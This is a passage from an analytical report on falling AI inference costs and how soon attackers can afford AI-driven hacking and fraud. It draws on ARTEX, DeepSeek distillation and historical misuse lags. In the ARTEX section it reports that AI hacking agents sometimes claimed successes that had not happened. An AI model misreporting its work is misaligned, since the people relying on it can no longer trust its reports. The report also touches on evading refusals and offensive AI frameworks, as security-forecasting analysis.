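| AIME (mathematics) | Same | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | Gundlach and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Same | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | Gundlach and colleagues |
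| FrontierMath, 27% score | April to December 2025 | About 5-fold | Epoch AI |
| WeirdML and Aider Polyglot (programming) | From June 2023 | About 64-fold | *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* |
| Economy models, quality not fixed | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold | Du |

The figures in brackets are 90% confidence intervals. The interval for SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to hacking, is based on only thirteen data points and includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose.

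How fast prices fall depends as much on the level of ability as on the subject. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. Dangerous capabilities are likely to start in the highest band, so their costs may fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

The first demonstration of a capability can also be very wasteful. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, using 172 times as much computing as a cheaper setting. This cost an estimated $3,000 to $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 a puzzle, about 260 to 390 times less. OpenAI had spent heavily to show that the score was possible, which left plenty of room for savings.

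Benchmarks probably make prices seem to fall faster than they do. Epoch AI notes that small distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle on other tasks. It also suspects that models below some size can't be capable general agents, however well they are trained. If so, an attacker who needs a long series of steps to go right would have to keep paying for a larger model.

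### How soon it runs on a gaming computer

In 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models running on one top gaming chip, which cost under $2,500, matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged the best models by 5 to 22 months. Toner more cautiously estimates that a task takes a couple of years to move from a large cluster to a laptop. Epoch AI says the lag in real use may be longer than it measured, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. The lag in hacking ability may also differ.

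In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) examined over 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed to reach one middling benchmark score had shrunk about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated how much computing several past cases of online fraud and disinformation would have needed if small models had done the work, and found that consumer hardware could have handled nearly all of them. The estimate covers only the computing, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough to succeed.

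Even the lone attackers on RAND's scale of attackers can usually afford a gaming GPU, so the cost of the model probably no longer stops anyone from committing fraud that needs only fluent text or a cloned voice. Cost can still limit attackers on tasks that need the best AI agents.

### Estimating the date

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, the time left until it reaches a threshold is:

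years to threshold = ln(starting cost / threshold) / ln(yearly fall factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and the starting cost is today's deployment cost. If an attack costs $20,000 per success and an actor's threshold is $200, the cost has to fall 100-fold. That takes 3.3 years if the cost falls fourfold a year, 2 years if it falls tenfold, and 14 months if it falls 50-fold.

A mistake about the starting cost shifts the date much less than a mistake about how fast the cost falls. If the attack really costs $40,000, the date is six months later at a fourfold yearly fall and less than four months later at a tenfold one. But across the 90% interval for GPQA-Diamond alone, 2.4- to 11.5-fold a year, the same 100-fold fall takes anywhere from 1.9 to 5.1 years.

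The formula also gives the delay between when a richer attacker can afford an attack and when a poorer one can. A criminal group with $1 million can spend 100 times as much as an individual with $10,000. If only their budgets hold them back, the individual will be able to afford the attack 3.3 years, 2 years or 14 months after the group, at the same three rates. The starting cost doesn't affect this delay, as long as neither can afford the attack yet.

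Only the part of the cost that AI lowers will fall at these rates. Suppose $150 of the $20,000 is for something whose price stays the same, such as renting a server. The rest must then fall from $19,850 to $50, which takes 2.6 years at tenfold a year instead of 2. If the unchanging part costs more than $200, the attack never gets cheap enough, however fast models improve. The formula also assumes a steady fall, but algorithms tend to improve through separate inventions, and the cost can drop abruptly when one arrives. Pilz and colleagues list several such inventions from image recognition.

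### Longer tasks, larger bills

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that forecasts of AI ability were leaving out cost. Many forecasters rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and Ord asked how an agent's cost per hour of human work replaced had changed over the same period.

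Ord's evidence was a chart that METR published with its tests of GPT-5. The chart plots each model's time horizon against the money spent per task. Each curve rises steeply, then flattens. Ord marked a "sweet spot" on each curve, where the cost per hour of work is lowest, and a "saturation point", where it takes 10% more money to extend the horizon by 1%.

At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the longest tasks they could handle. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that practical use would lag further and further behind the headline trend in horizons,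 since a capability would be impractically expensive when it first appeared.

Ord called this evidence moderate. It came from a handful of models, and the prices for the OpenAI ones were estimates that could be several times too high. His hourly figures are also flawed because he divides the spending limit per task by the time horizon. A model reaches its longest horizon partly by succeeding at tasks much longer than that horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, though Ord's method implies a budget of over $10. Recent frontier models complete tasks near their own time horizons for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that share has not risen. These figures leave out failed runs. Including them should perhaps double or triple the cost per success at the length where half the runs succeed,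 which is still far below the human cost.

Epoch AI replies instead that Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, so his data can't show how cheap each ability became afterwards. In its example, an AI can rebuild a complex web tool for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later.

Ord's trend and Epoch AI's can both be true, and the formula shows how they combine. Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold a year while the cost of each year's new record rises. If the record's cost rises threefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, each year's new capability takes about six months longer than the previous year's to fall to a given cost. If it rises eighteenfold, the high end, the capability takes 15 months longer. In either case, the most advanced capabilities would stay out of poor attackers'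 reach for longer after each successive demonstration.

*Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model built on Ord's work, reaches a more extreme conclusion, that the cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task. It assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with each additional stretch of work of a fixed length, called its half-life. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour and costs $1 an hour. It completes a ten-hour task once in 1,024 attempts on average, at $10 each, so a success costs $10,240. Cutting the price tenfold lowers that to $1,024, while doubling the half-life to two hours lowers it to $320 with no price cut. If the assumption is right, a forecast based only on token prices will put long attacks too far in the future whenever reliability improves.

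The assumption probably exaggerates the difficulty. An agent that notices and corrects a mistake doesn't have to restart the task, and newer agents recover from mistakes better than older ones.

### What a cheap test misses

Test results depend on how much testers spend. Testers usually limit the number of tokens an agent can use per task. Until recently the limit hardly mattered, because agents got stuck long before they reached it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this had begun to change for hacking tasks in November 2025. In March 2026, AISI reported that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

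AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measured how a model's token budget affects the longest hacking task it can complete 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled human about two hours, and with 50 million they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster with the larger budget. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

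A cheap test can therefore miss a capability that exists at a higher price, and a forecaster who took the result at face value would think nobody had yet demonstrated that capability. The 50-million-token runs used 20 times as many tokens as the cheaper ones. If costs fall tenfold a year, a 20-fold drop takes 16 months, and at fourfold a year it takes just over two years. An attacker could then do 14-hour tasks for what two-hour tasks cost at the time of the test, even if no better model had appeared.

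Even the larger token budgets cost little. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, 50 million tokens cost $150. If an attacker failed ten times for every success, the tokens would cost $1,650 per success, which the lone attacker on RAND's scale could afford. For these hacking tasks, the price of tokens is already a weak barrier, and skill, access to the best models and the other costs of an attack matter more.

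McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that most of the gains between model generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens. An older model may never complete a task at any price, so the formula applies only once a newer model succeeds and there is a starting cost. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish a curve of ability against computing power instead of a single score. A forecaster could read the starting cost directly from such a curve.

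Larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, as it often can in hacking. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its normal budget. A low-budget test is therefore more likely to miss hacking ability than the ability to give laboratory advice.

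## Sudden drops in cost

Any forecast that assumes a steady yearly fall in deployment cost will fail if the cost collapses, meaning that it drops so abruptly that many actors cross their cost thresholds almost at once. A trend can be very fast without being a collapse. The fastest one Epoch AI measured, 900-fold a year, cuts the price by about 43% each month, so anyone who checks prices monthly can see a threshold approaching. In a collapse, the cost falls within days or weeks by as much as it would have fallen in about a year on trend. A tenfold drop overnight, for example, equals 12 months of a tenfold yearly trend, or 20 months of a fourfold one.

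### Why a small price cut can release many attackers

Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out an attack that costs $1,100 per success. The most each would pay per success ranges from $100 to $1 million, with 2,500 people in each tenfold band. About 7,400 of them would already pay $1,100. Cutting the price by 10%, to $990, would add only about 114 people, and halving it instead would add about 750.

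In the second case, all 10,000 thresholds are spread evenly between $900 and $1,100. Nobody attacks at $1,100, but the same 10% cut, to $990, leads 5,500 people to attack.

Cost thresholds for using AI cluster when attackers face the same constraint. If many criminals buy access to hacked computers at the same market price, AI becomes the better choice for all of them once it undercuts that price. Similarly, if many amateurs would need to hire the same kind of specialist, a tool that replaces the specialist lowers the cost for all of them at the same time. Thresholds are more spread out when attackers' budgets differ.

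A sudden wave of attacks is weak evidence that costs fell suddenly, because a gradual fall would produce the same wave if attacks became worthwhile for many criminals at about the same cost. Criminals don't publish these thresholds, so an analyst would need the price history to tell whether the fall was sudden or gradual.

### Open releases, copying and theft

The release of a strong open-weight model can make the cost of misuse collapse because it removes the developer's control. Before the release, an attacker may have to pay for stolen accounts or work around refusals. Afterwards, those costs disappear for everyone who can run the model or rent it from a company that hosts it, and nobody can recall the copies. A similar ability has usually appeared in a closed model some months before, which is a fairly good warning, though only the open model's developer knows the exact release date.

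DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, seemed to cause a sudden drop in cost in January 2025 when it released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems at length. R1 appeared to match OpenAI's o1, first shown about four months earlier, for a reported training cost of about $6 million. Investors sold technology shares because they feared that companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia might lose their dominance, according to CTV News.

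The cost depends on what one counts. The $6 million was roughly the cost of V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024 and later built R1 on. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned against judging the cost of frontier models by that figure, because it covers only the last training run. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The chip time in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds up to about 147,000 hours, which makes the price $2 per chip-hour. The $294,000 leaves out the researchers' earlier experiments on a smaller model.

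SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, for machines it shared with the investment fund High-Flyer. This estimate does not show that DeepSeek lied about the smaller figures, an accusation that Epoch AI examined and found implausible. At the three AI companies Epoch AI could compare, final training runs used less than half of the computing used for research and development.

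Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even the low figure was unsurprising. DatacenterDynamics reported him as saying that training costs had historically fallen about fourfold a year. Since V3 was also somewhat less capable than the American models of a year earlier, he thought a cost eight times lower would be "on trend". Amodei runs a competitor and was calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But his fourfold rate is close to the one Pilz and colleagues gave for image recognition between 2017 and 2021.

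R1 suddenly changed who could use a reasoning model without its developer's supervision, even if Amodei is right that it was not a collapse in the cost of training. Users had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025, without having to pay for its training or the servers behind it. Few could run the full 671-billion-parameter model at home, so most people on small budgets would have had to rent it or use a smaller model.

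Some developers may have kept their costs down by training on a stronger model's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes several ways to do this. A developer can train on the stronger model's answers and written reasoning, or use the stronger model to filter other training data or to grade the new model's attempts at hard problems. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

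Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that those 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost $2.25 million to $6 million, which a company can pay but most criminals can't. A third of the tokens would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims. DeepSeek also had less than a third, because MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges.

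It is still disputed whether R1 itself learned from a rival's outputs. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though V3's training text from the web would have included some AI writing. One referee, Lewis Tunstall, thought other laboratories' replications showed that the method probably worked without copying. But Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. That is better evidence about R1 than the 2026 disclosure, which concerned a different company's models. Neither shows how much any copying helped. CNAS notes that measuring this would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

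The developer of the stronger model may get some warning of copying by looking for suspicious traffic, but it can't easily stop it. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, and when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. A finished copy is as permanent as any other model, and Just Security warns that the original's safeguards may not carry over. But copying doesn't seem to have caused a sudden jump in capability. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, which suggests that copying has mostly helped their developers keep up.

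Theft of a closed model's weights would give the least warning. The thief would want to hide it, and RAND noted that advanced hacking often stays hidden for years. If a government stole the weights and kept them secret, the model would gain one well-funded user, which cost had probably never held back. If the thief published the weights, the effect would be like that of an open release, but without the safety work a developer can do beforehand. In either case, the owner couldn't get the model back.

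### Harnesses, tools and the last human step

The cost can also drop suddenly without any change to the model if someone writes a better harness. For example, Poetiq's software lifted Google's Gemini 3 Pro well past every commercial model on ARC Prize's list. A small team can write a harness in private, so outsiders may get no warning before it appears. The developer of a closed model can respond by closing accounts or retraining the model to refuse. Nobody can prevent people from combining an open-weight model with the new harness.

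Automating the last human step can cause an even larger drop, because until then the cost can't fall below that person's wages. In the browser-extension experiment by Carlini and colleagues, automatic checking would have made each serious flaw 11 to 101 times cheaper to find than checking by hand. Observers can usually tell where such a drop would come from by listing the steps that still need a person and testing models on each. The date is harder to predict, because the cost may fall little until the last step is automated and then fall to almost nothing. A published method can't be withdrawn, but if it depends on a closed model, the developer can restrict access to that model.

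A packaged tool or criminal service saves people from having to assemble the parts themselves. In July 2026, a developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free hacking framework that works with whichever language model the user connects to it. The developer said it was for authorised security testing, but both criminals and state-aligned hackers used it. On 8 October, the developer withdrew the code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

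Its use kept growing. Each operator controls ARTEX through a console, a web page that runs on the operator's own server, and researchers can count the consoles that are visible from the internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported a count covering 1 June to 24 November:

| Visible ARTEX consoles | Number |
|---|---|
| New per week in August | Fewer than 10 |
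| New per week after the withdrawal | 900 to 1,300 |
| Total found | 8,427 |
| First seen after the withdrawal | 7,596 |
| Online in the final week | About 4,200 |
| Online for 30 days or more | 1,458 |

ARTEX kept spreading after the withdrawal, but the withdrawal probably didn't start the spread. The table implies that 831 consoles appeared before the withdrawal. If the weeks of June and July were no busier than those of August, at least 700 of these consoles appeared between the start of September and 8 October. That is well over 100 a week, more than ten times the August rate.

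These numbers are not counts of attackers. Many consoles belonged to security researchers, or to red teams hired to look for weaknesses. The researchers who counted the consoles did so by internet address, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. That may have happened often, since the median console was reachable for only eight days. In a separate scan published on 5 November, the security company Censys found 1,465 consoles, but Poireault (2026), in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, noted that about 650 of them sat in two blocks of identically configured servers. That leaves roughly 815 that looked distinct.

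Both counts also miss consoles on private networks or behind firewalls. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) judged that the true total was probably much higher than the visible one. Double counting inflates the counts, but it alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold rise in new consoles per week unless operators also began moving their servers far more often.

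Publicity could explain much of it, however. In October the security company CrowdStrike and then Microsoft linked ARTEX to real attacks, and those reports would have attracted researchers as well as criminals. Some experienced hackers may have switched to ARTEX from other tools. On the day the original disappeared, someone posted an English translation, and 19% of the consoles whose language the researchers could identify were in English.

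Cost probably played a part too. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations, so it mainly saves them skilled labour. Poireault reported that the security company Check Point found ARTEX agents running large-scale attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars, which even a lone attacker on RAND's scale could afford. The agents still failed and sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened, so somebody had to check their results. In the consoles they controlled, attackers most often chose cheap models from DeepSeek. ARTEX therefore combined two of the causes of a collapse in cost, by packaging the skilled work and running on cheap models that others had already released.

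Withdrawing a public tool does little once people have copied it. By 24 November the English translation had more than 6,900 forks, which are copies that other users can develop on their own. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were offering ARTEX for anyone to download, and a commercial version was also in circulation. Autumn-27 promised to stop updating the tool, but other people were already maintaining their own versions. In November, the company ThreatBook also discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, another hacking tool that attackers had abused, but independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

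### Can anyone see a collapse coming?

Toner worried that a new technique could make existing models much better at hacking without warning. If sudden drops in cost were unforeseeable, the evidence available beforehand would not have helped predict them in these two cases.

There was useful evidence before R1's release that such a model was coming. DeepSeek had published V3, with a detailed technical report, almost a month earlier, and OpenAI had already shown that long reasoning improved results. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the people R1 startled "had missed many of the previous steps". That is easy to say afterwards, and R1 also startled investors with a great deal of money at stake. An observer in December 2024 could reasonably have predicted a cheap open reasoning model within the next year, but predicting that DeepSeek would release one in January would have been much harder.

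There were signs a few weeks before ARTEX took off. Within ten weeks it had gathered an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Malicious use had begun by August, and the number of new consoles was already climbing steeply in September, before the surge that followed the withdrawal. But in June a forecaster would have been watching older frameworks such as PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI, which ARTEX later overtook by a wide margin. The forecaster could have predicted a tool of this kind, but not which tool would take off or when.

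The earliest sign of a sudden drop in cost is a demonstration that works but is very expensive or depends on a single human step, because in either case the cost could still fall a lot. Forecasters can look for this sign by testing a model with several harnesses and larger token budgets. The next sign is a closed model that can do something dangerous that no open model can. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is a rough estimate of how long open models take to catch up, but it is an average over many abilities and may be wrong for hacking.

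Prices on criminal markets could show where thresholds cluster. If AI is about to become cheaper than stolen access, a modest price cut may have a large effect. Later signs include translations, paid versions and a rising weekly number of copies. The weekly number is more useful than the total, which was still small for ARTEX in early September. Stars are a weaker sign because people give them out of curiosity, and many popular tools never cause a wave of attacks.

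A forecast can allow for sudden drops in cost even if their timing is unpredictable. Suppose an attack has to get 100 times cheaper to reach the threshold and its cost falls tenfold a year, so the trend would take two years. Suppose also, as a guess, that drops large enough to close the gap at once happen at random, on average 0.3 times a year. The chance of crossing the threshold within a year is then 26%, compared with zero from the trend alone, and the average wait falls from 2 years to 1.5. If the cost falls only fourfold a year, the average wait falls from 3.3 years to 2.1. The possibility of a sudden drop therefore shortens the forecast wait most when costs are otherwise falling slowly.

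## How long earlier technologies took to be misused

Forecasters who rely only on price trends can miss a sudden drop in cost, so they also need to look at how long people took to misuse earlier technologies. Economists have recorded lawful adoption much better than anyone has recorded misuse.

### How fast countries adopt new technologies

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. In a 2008 draft, they had estimated an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

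One study inferred when each country started using a technology from the shape of its usage curve. Use of a new technology climbs steeply soon after it arrives and then levels off, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. The method gave usable results for 65% of the country-technology pairs. Most of the other results implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

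Adoption has been getting faster for two hundred years. A technology invented ten years after another took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach a country. This lag shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so computers can't be the whole explanation. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends this research to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years.

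| Technology | Invention year used | Average lag, in years | Lag of the fastest tenth of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32 or less |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 or less |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 or less |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 or less |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 or less |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 or less |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 2 or less |

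The trend has large exceptions, such as solar power, which took longer to spread than cars. The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and his co-authors date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives a lag of 37 years, but people were driving electric cars in the 1890s.

These figures are a poor guide to how soon one attacker could misuse a technology. A country that adopts the car needs roads, fuel and repair shops, and a company that adopts new software has to retrain its staff. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that an attacker can do harm without any slow organisational change. Misuse also begins with the quickest attacker, not the typical one. The average country took 49 years to adopt electricity, but the first users anywhere had it almost at once.

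Attackers also lose time hiding, finding accomplices and collecting money that banks and police are trying to stop. The time lawful users take to adopt a technology could therefore be longer or shorter than the time attackers take, and only the history of particular crimes can show which.

### Extortion by encryption

In December 1989, someone mailed out floppy disks that supposedly held a program for judging a person's risk of AIDS. After the computer had restarted 90 times, the program scrambled the names of the user's files and displayed a demand for a cashier's cheque, sent to a post office box in Panama. According to TechRadar's *35 years on* (2024), a history by a researcher at the security company Cisco Talos, the scheme failed because distributing the program and collecting the money were too difficult. The program was also flawed, because anyone who examined it could extract the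 key that undid the damage.

Adam Young and Moti Yung, then at Columbia University, described an attack without that flaw in 1996. They used public-key cryptography, in which one key locks a file and a different key unlocks it, so the extortionist never has to put the unlocking key on the victim's computer. They also suggested that the attacker could demand electronic money. They wanted to warn people, and recommended backups as a defence. They recalled in *Cryptovirology* (2017) that some listeners thought the attack was pointless and others were sure no victim would ever pay.

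Criminals began to use encryption for extortion in December 2004, with a program called GPCode that targeted Russian users. Its early versions used a homemade cipher that was easy to break. Criminals also had trouble collecting ransoms because police could trace bank transfers. Some told victims to call premium-rate phone numbers or to buy goods from an online pharmacy and send in the receipt. Others used virtual currencies until regulators restricted them.

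CryptoLocker, the first highly successful ransomware, appeared around September 2013. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* reports that it had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014, and cites an estimate that victims paid over $27 million in the first two months. Other criminals soon released similar ransomware.

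The obvious change since 2004 was bitcoin. Only the recipient can reverse a bitcoin payment, and the gang didn't need money mules. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) reported that laundering services charged about 2.5%, or about $7.50 on a $300 ransom. CryptoLocker at first accepted three other payment methods, including prepaid vouchers, but *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* (2023) reports that it eventually accepted only bitcoin.

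But bitcoin had existed since January 2009, so it can't fully explain why the breakthrough came in 2013. The gang also needed a way to reach victims. US prosecutors alleged that the people behind CryptoLocker also ran Gameover Zeus, a network of 500,000 to a million hijacked computers that had emerged in 2011 to steal bank passwords. Adding extortion would have cost them little. They also needed programmers who could use cryptography correctly, whom many of their imitators lacked. Mistakes in TorLocker, a later program, made it possible to recover the files in more than 70% of cases.

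The price of computing had almost no effect on this delay. Extortionists were mainly waiting for a safe way to be paid, and even those who had one could fail for lack of skill.

### Strong cryptography

Cheaper computing was important to the spread of cryptography. Until the 1970s, strong encryption needed special machines or mainframes costing millions of dollars, so a few governments could control who had it. In 1977 three researchers at MIT published RSA, a public-key encryption method that anyone could study, but most people couldn't use it because home computers were far too slow. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that brought public-key encryption to ordinary personal computers.

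The delay was 14 years. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same calculation cost about 1/128 as much in 1991 as in 1977. Price probably wasn't the only obstacle. Few people in 1977 had a network for sending encrypted messages, and email, which PGP was written for, became common much later.

The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann, but people copied his program anyway, and court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed most of the restrictions. Nearly all use of encryption software was lawful and made computers safer. But in January 1995, police in Manila found encrypted files on a laptop belonging to Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center two years earlier.

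This is the closest historical parallel to a fall in the cost of running AI models. The method was public and easy to copy, and it spread once ordinary people could afford the computing power it required.

### Drones, faces and voices

In September 2011 the FBI arrested a Massachusetts man who planned to fly model aircraft packed with explosives into the Pentagon. He had the motive and the aircraft, but undercover agents supplied the explosives. Flying such a model also took practice. That changed in January 2013, when the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small drone that used satellite positioning to hold itself steady and cost less than $700.

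In October 2016 an Islamic State drone carrying a hidden bomb killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. By early 2017 the group was regularly dropping small munitions from drones around Mosul. It had no air force and no cheaper way to attack from above, and it already had explosives, workshops and enemy troops nearby. Many people in peaceful countries owned similar drones, but almost none of them armed one, so once drones were cheap, misuse depended on motive and access to explosives.

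Misuse of face-swapped video began much sooner. In March 2016, researchers demonstrated software that could transfer one person's expressions onto another person's face in an existing video. In late 2017, an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. These videos were both the technique's public debut and its first known misuse. The user needed a gaming computer and photographs that were already online, but didn't need a way to collect money. By January 2018, someone had published an app that let people with much less skill do the same.

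Deepfakes took longer to be used for fraud than for harassment. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters faked the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Smaller frauds of this kind came earlier, so the lag was at most six years. Unlike harassers, the fraudsters needed a convincing group call, an employee with authority to make payments, and bank accounts to receive the money.

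Cloned voices took an intermediate time to be misused, perhaps 28 months. In November 2016 the software company Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a tool that used recordings of a person's voice to generate words they hadn't said. Adobe never released it, but other developers soon offered similar tools. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI, but nobody published proof, so the lag may have been longer.

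| Use | Demonstration | Real use | Lag | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by encryption, crude | 1996 | December 2004 | 8 years | Skill, payment |
| Extortion by encryption, on a large scale | 1996 | September 2013 | 17 years | Payment, then skill |
| Strong cryptography outside state control | 1977 | June 1991 | 14 years | Price of computing, networks |
| Armed hobby drones | January 2013 | October 2016 | 3 years 9 months | Motive, explosives |
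| Face-swapped pornography | Late 2017 | Late 2017 | None | Nothing was missing |
| Face-swapped video calls for fraud | Late 2017 | By January 2024 | Up to 6 years | Quality, ways to collect money |
| Cloned voices for fraud | November 2016 | March 2019 | 2 years 4 months | Access to tools |

We measure the drone's lag from the day it went on sale. Model aircraft had been able to carry a weight for decades before then, but counting from the first one would make the lag several times longer without explaining any more about what held attackers back.

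### The time from a software flaw to its use

Software flaws provide many more cases, with better dates. Mandiant calculates the mean time to exploit, the average number of days between the release of a fix and the first known attack that uses the flaw. Developers often disclose a flaw and release its fix on the same day, so this is roughly the time from disclosure to attack.

SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives Mandiant's early figures for how long attackers took to exploit vulnerabilities, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives Mandiant's figures for 2021 to 2023. The latest figures are in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Black Hat MEA's *From 745 days to 44* reports very different numbers from Flashpoint, which measures from disclosure.

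| Year | Mandiant's mean, in days | Flashpoint's mean, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 | |
| 2020 | 44 (to early 2021) | 745 |
| 2021 | 32 | 518 |
| 2022 | 32 | 405 |
| 2023 | 5 | 296 |
| 2024 | −1 | 115 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 44 |

The mean time from a fix to the first attack can be negative because attackers often use a flaw before a fix exists. Suppose they first used three flaws 60, 20 and 5 days before their fixes, and two others 10 and 40 days after. The mean is −35/5, or −7 days. Users who installed the fixes promptly would still have been safe from the two attacks that came after a fix.

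The mean time to exploit can fall even if attackers get no faster, because investigators get better at noticing attacks on secret flaws or because attackers use those flaws for longer before anyone finds out. Mandiant's analysts thought better detection might be one reason why 70% of the exploited flaws they studied from 2023 were attacked before a fix was available. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) reported a share of 58% in Mandiant's data for 2018 and 2019.

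Part of the fall may come from how Mandiant chose the flaws. The 60 flaws that Metrick and colleagues studied included some years-old ones, such as one catalogued in 2010 and first exploited in 2019. If the 63-day mean included that nine-year lag, it would account for about 55 of the 63 days. The 2023 set contained only flaws disclosed that year, so it could not include a lag that long. The same problem could explain much of Flashpoint's fall, if Flashpoint also groups flaws by year of disclosure.

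Other figures suggest less change. In the 2018–19 data, attackers had exploited about 70% of the flaws by one week after the fix, including those attacked before it. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports almost the same share from the security company Rapid7. The two companies see different incidents, and the comparison holds only if Rapid7 also counts attacks that began before disclosure.

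AI agents didn't cause most of the fall, whatever its true size. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 of those days came by 2023, before Big Sleep found its first flaw. Kutscher (2026) wrote in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* that even in 2025, most successful intrusions came from human and systemic failures, not from AI. By September 2026, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discovered and exploited flaws.

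An attack can pass quickly from one class of actor to another. The North Korean group APT37 was exploiting a secret flaw in Adobe's Flash Player by September 2017. After the flaw was disclosed, the Russian group APT28 began exploiting it within eight days, and criminals did so after about a month. Attackers also moved fast when someone else did the skilled work of writing the attack code. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws that attackers apparently began exploiting within two days of someone publishing such code.

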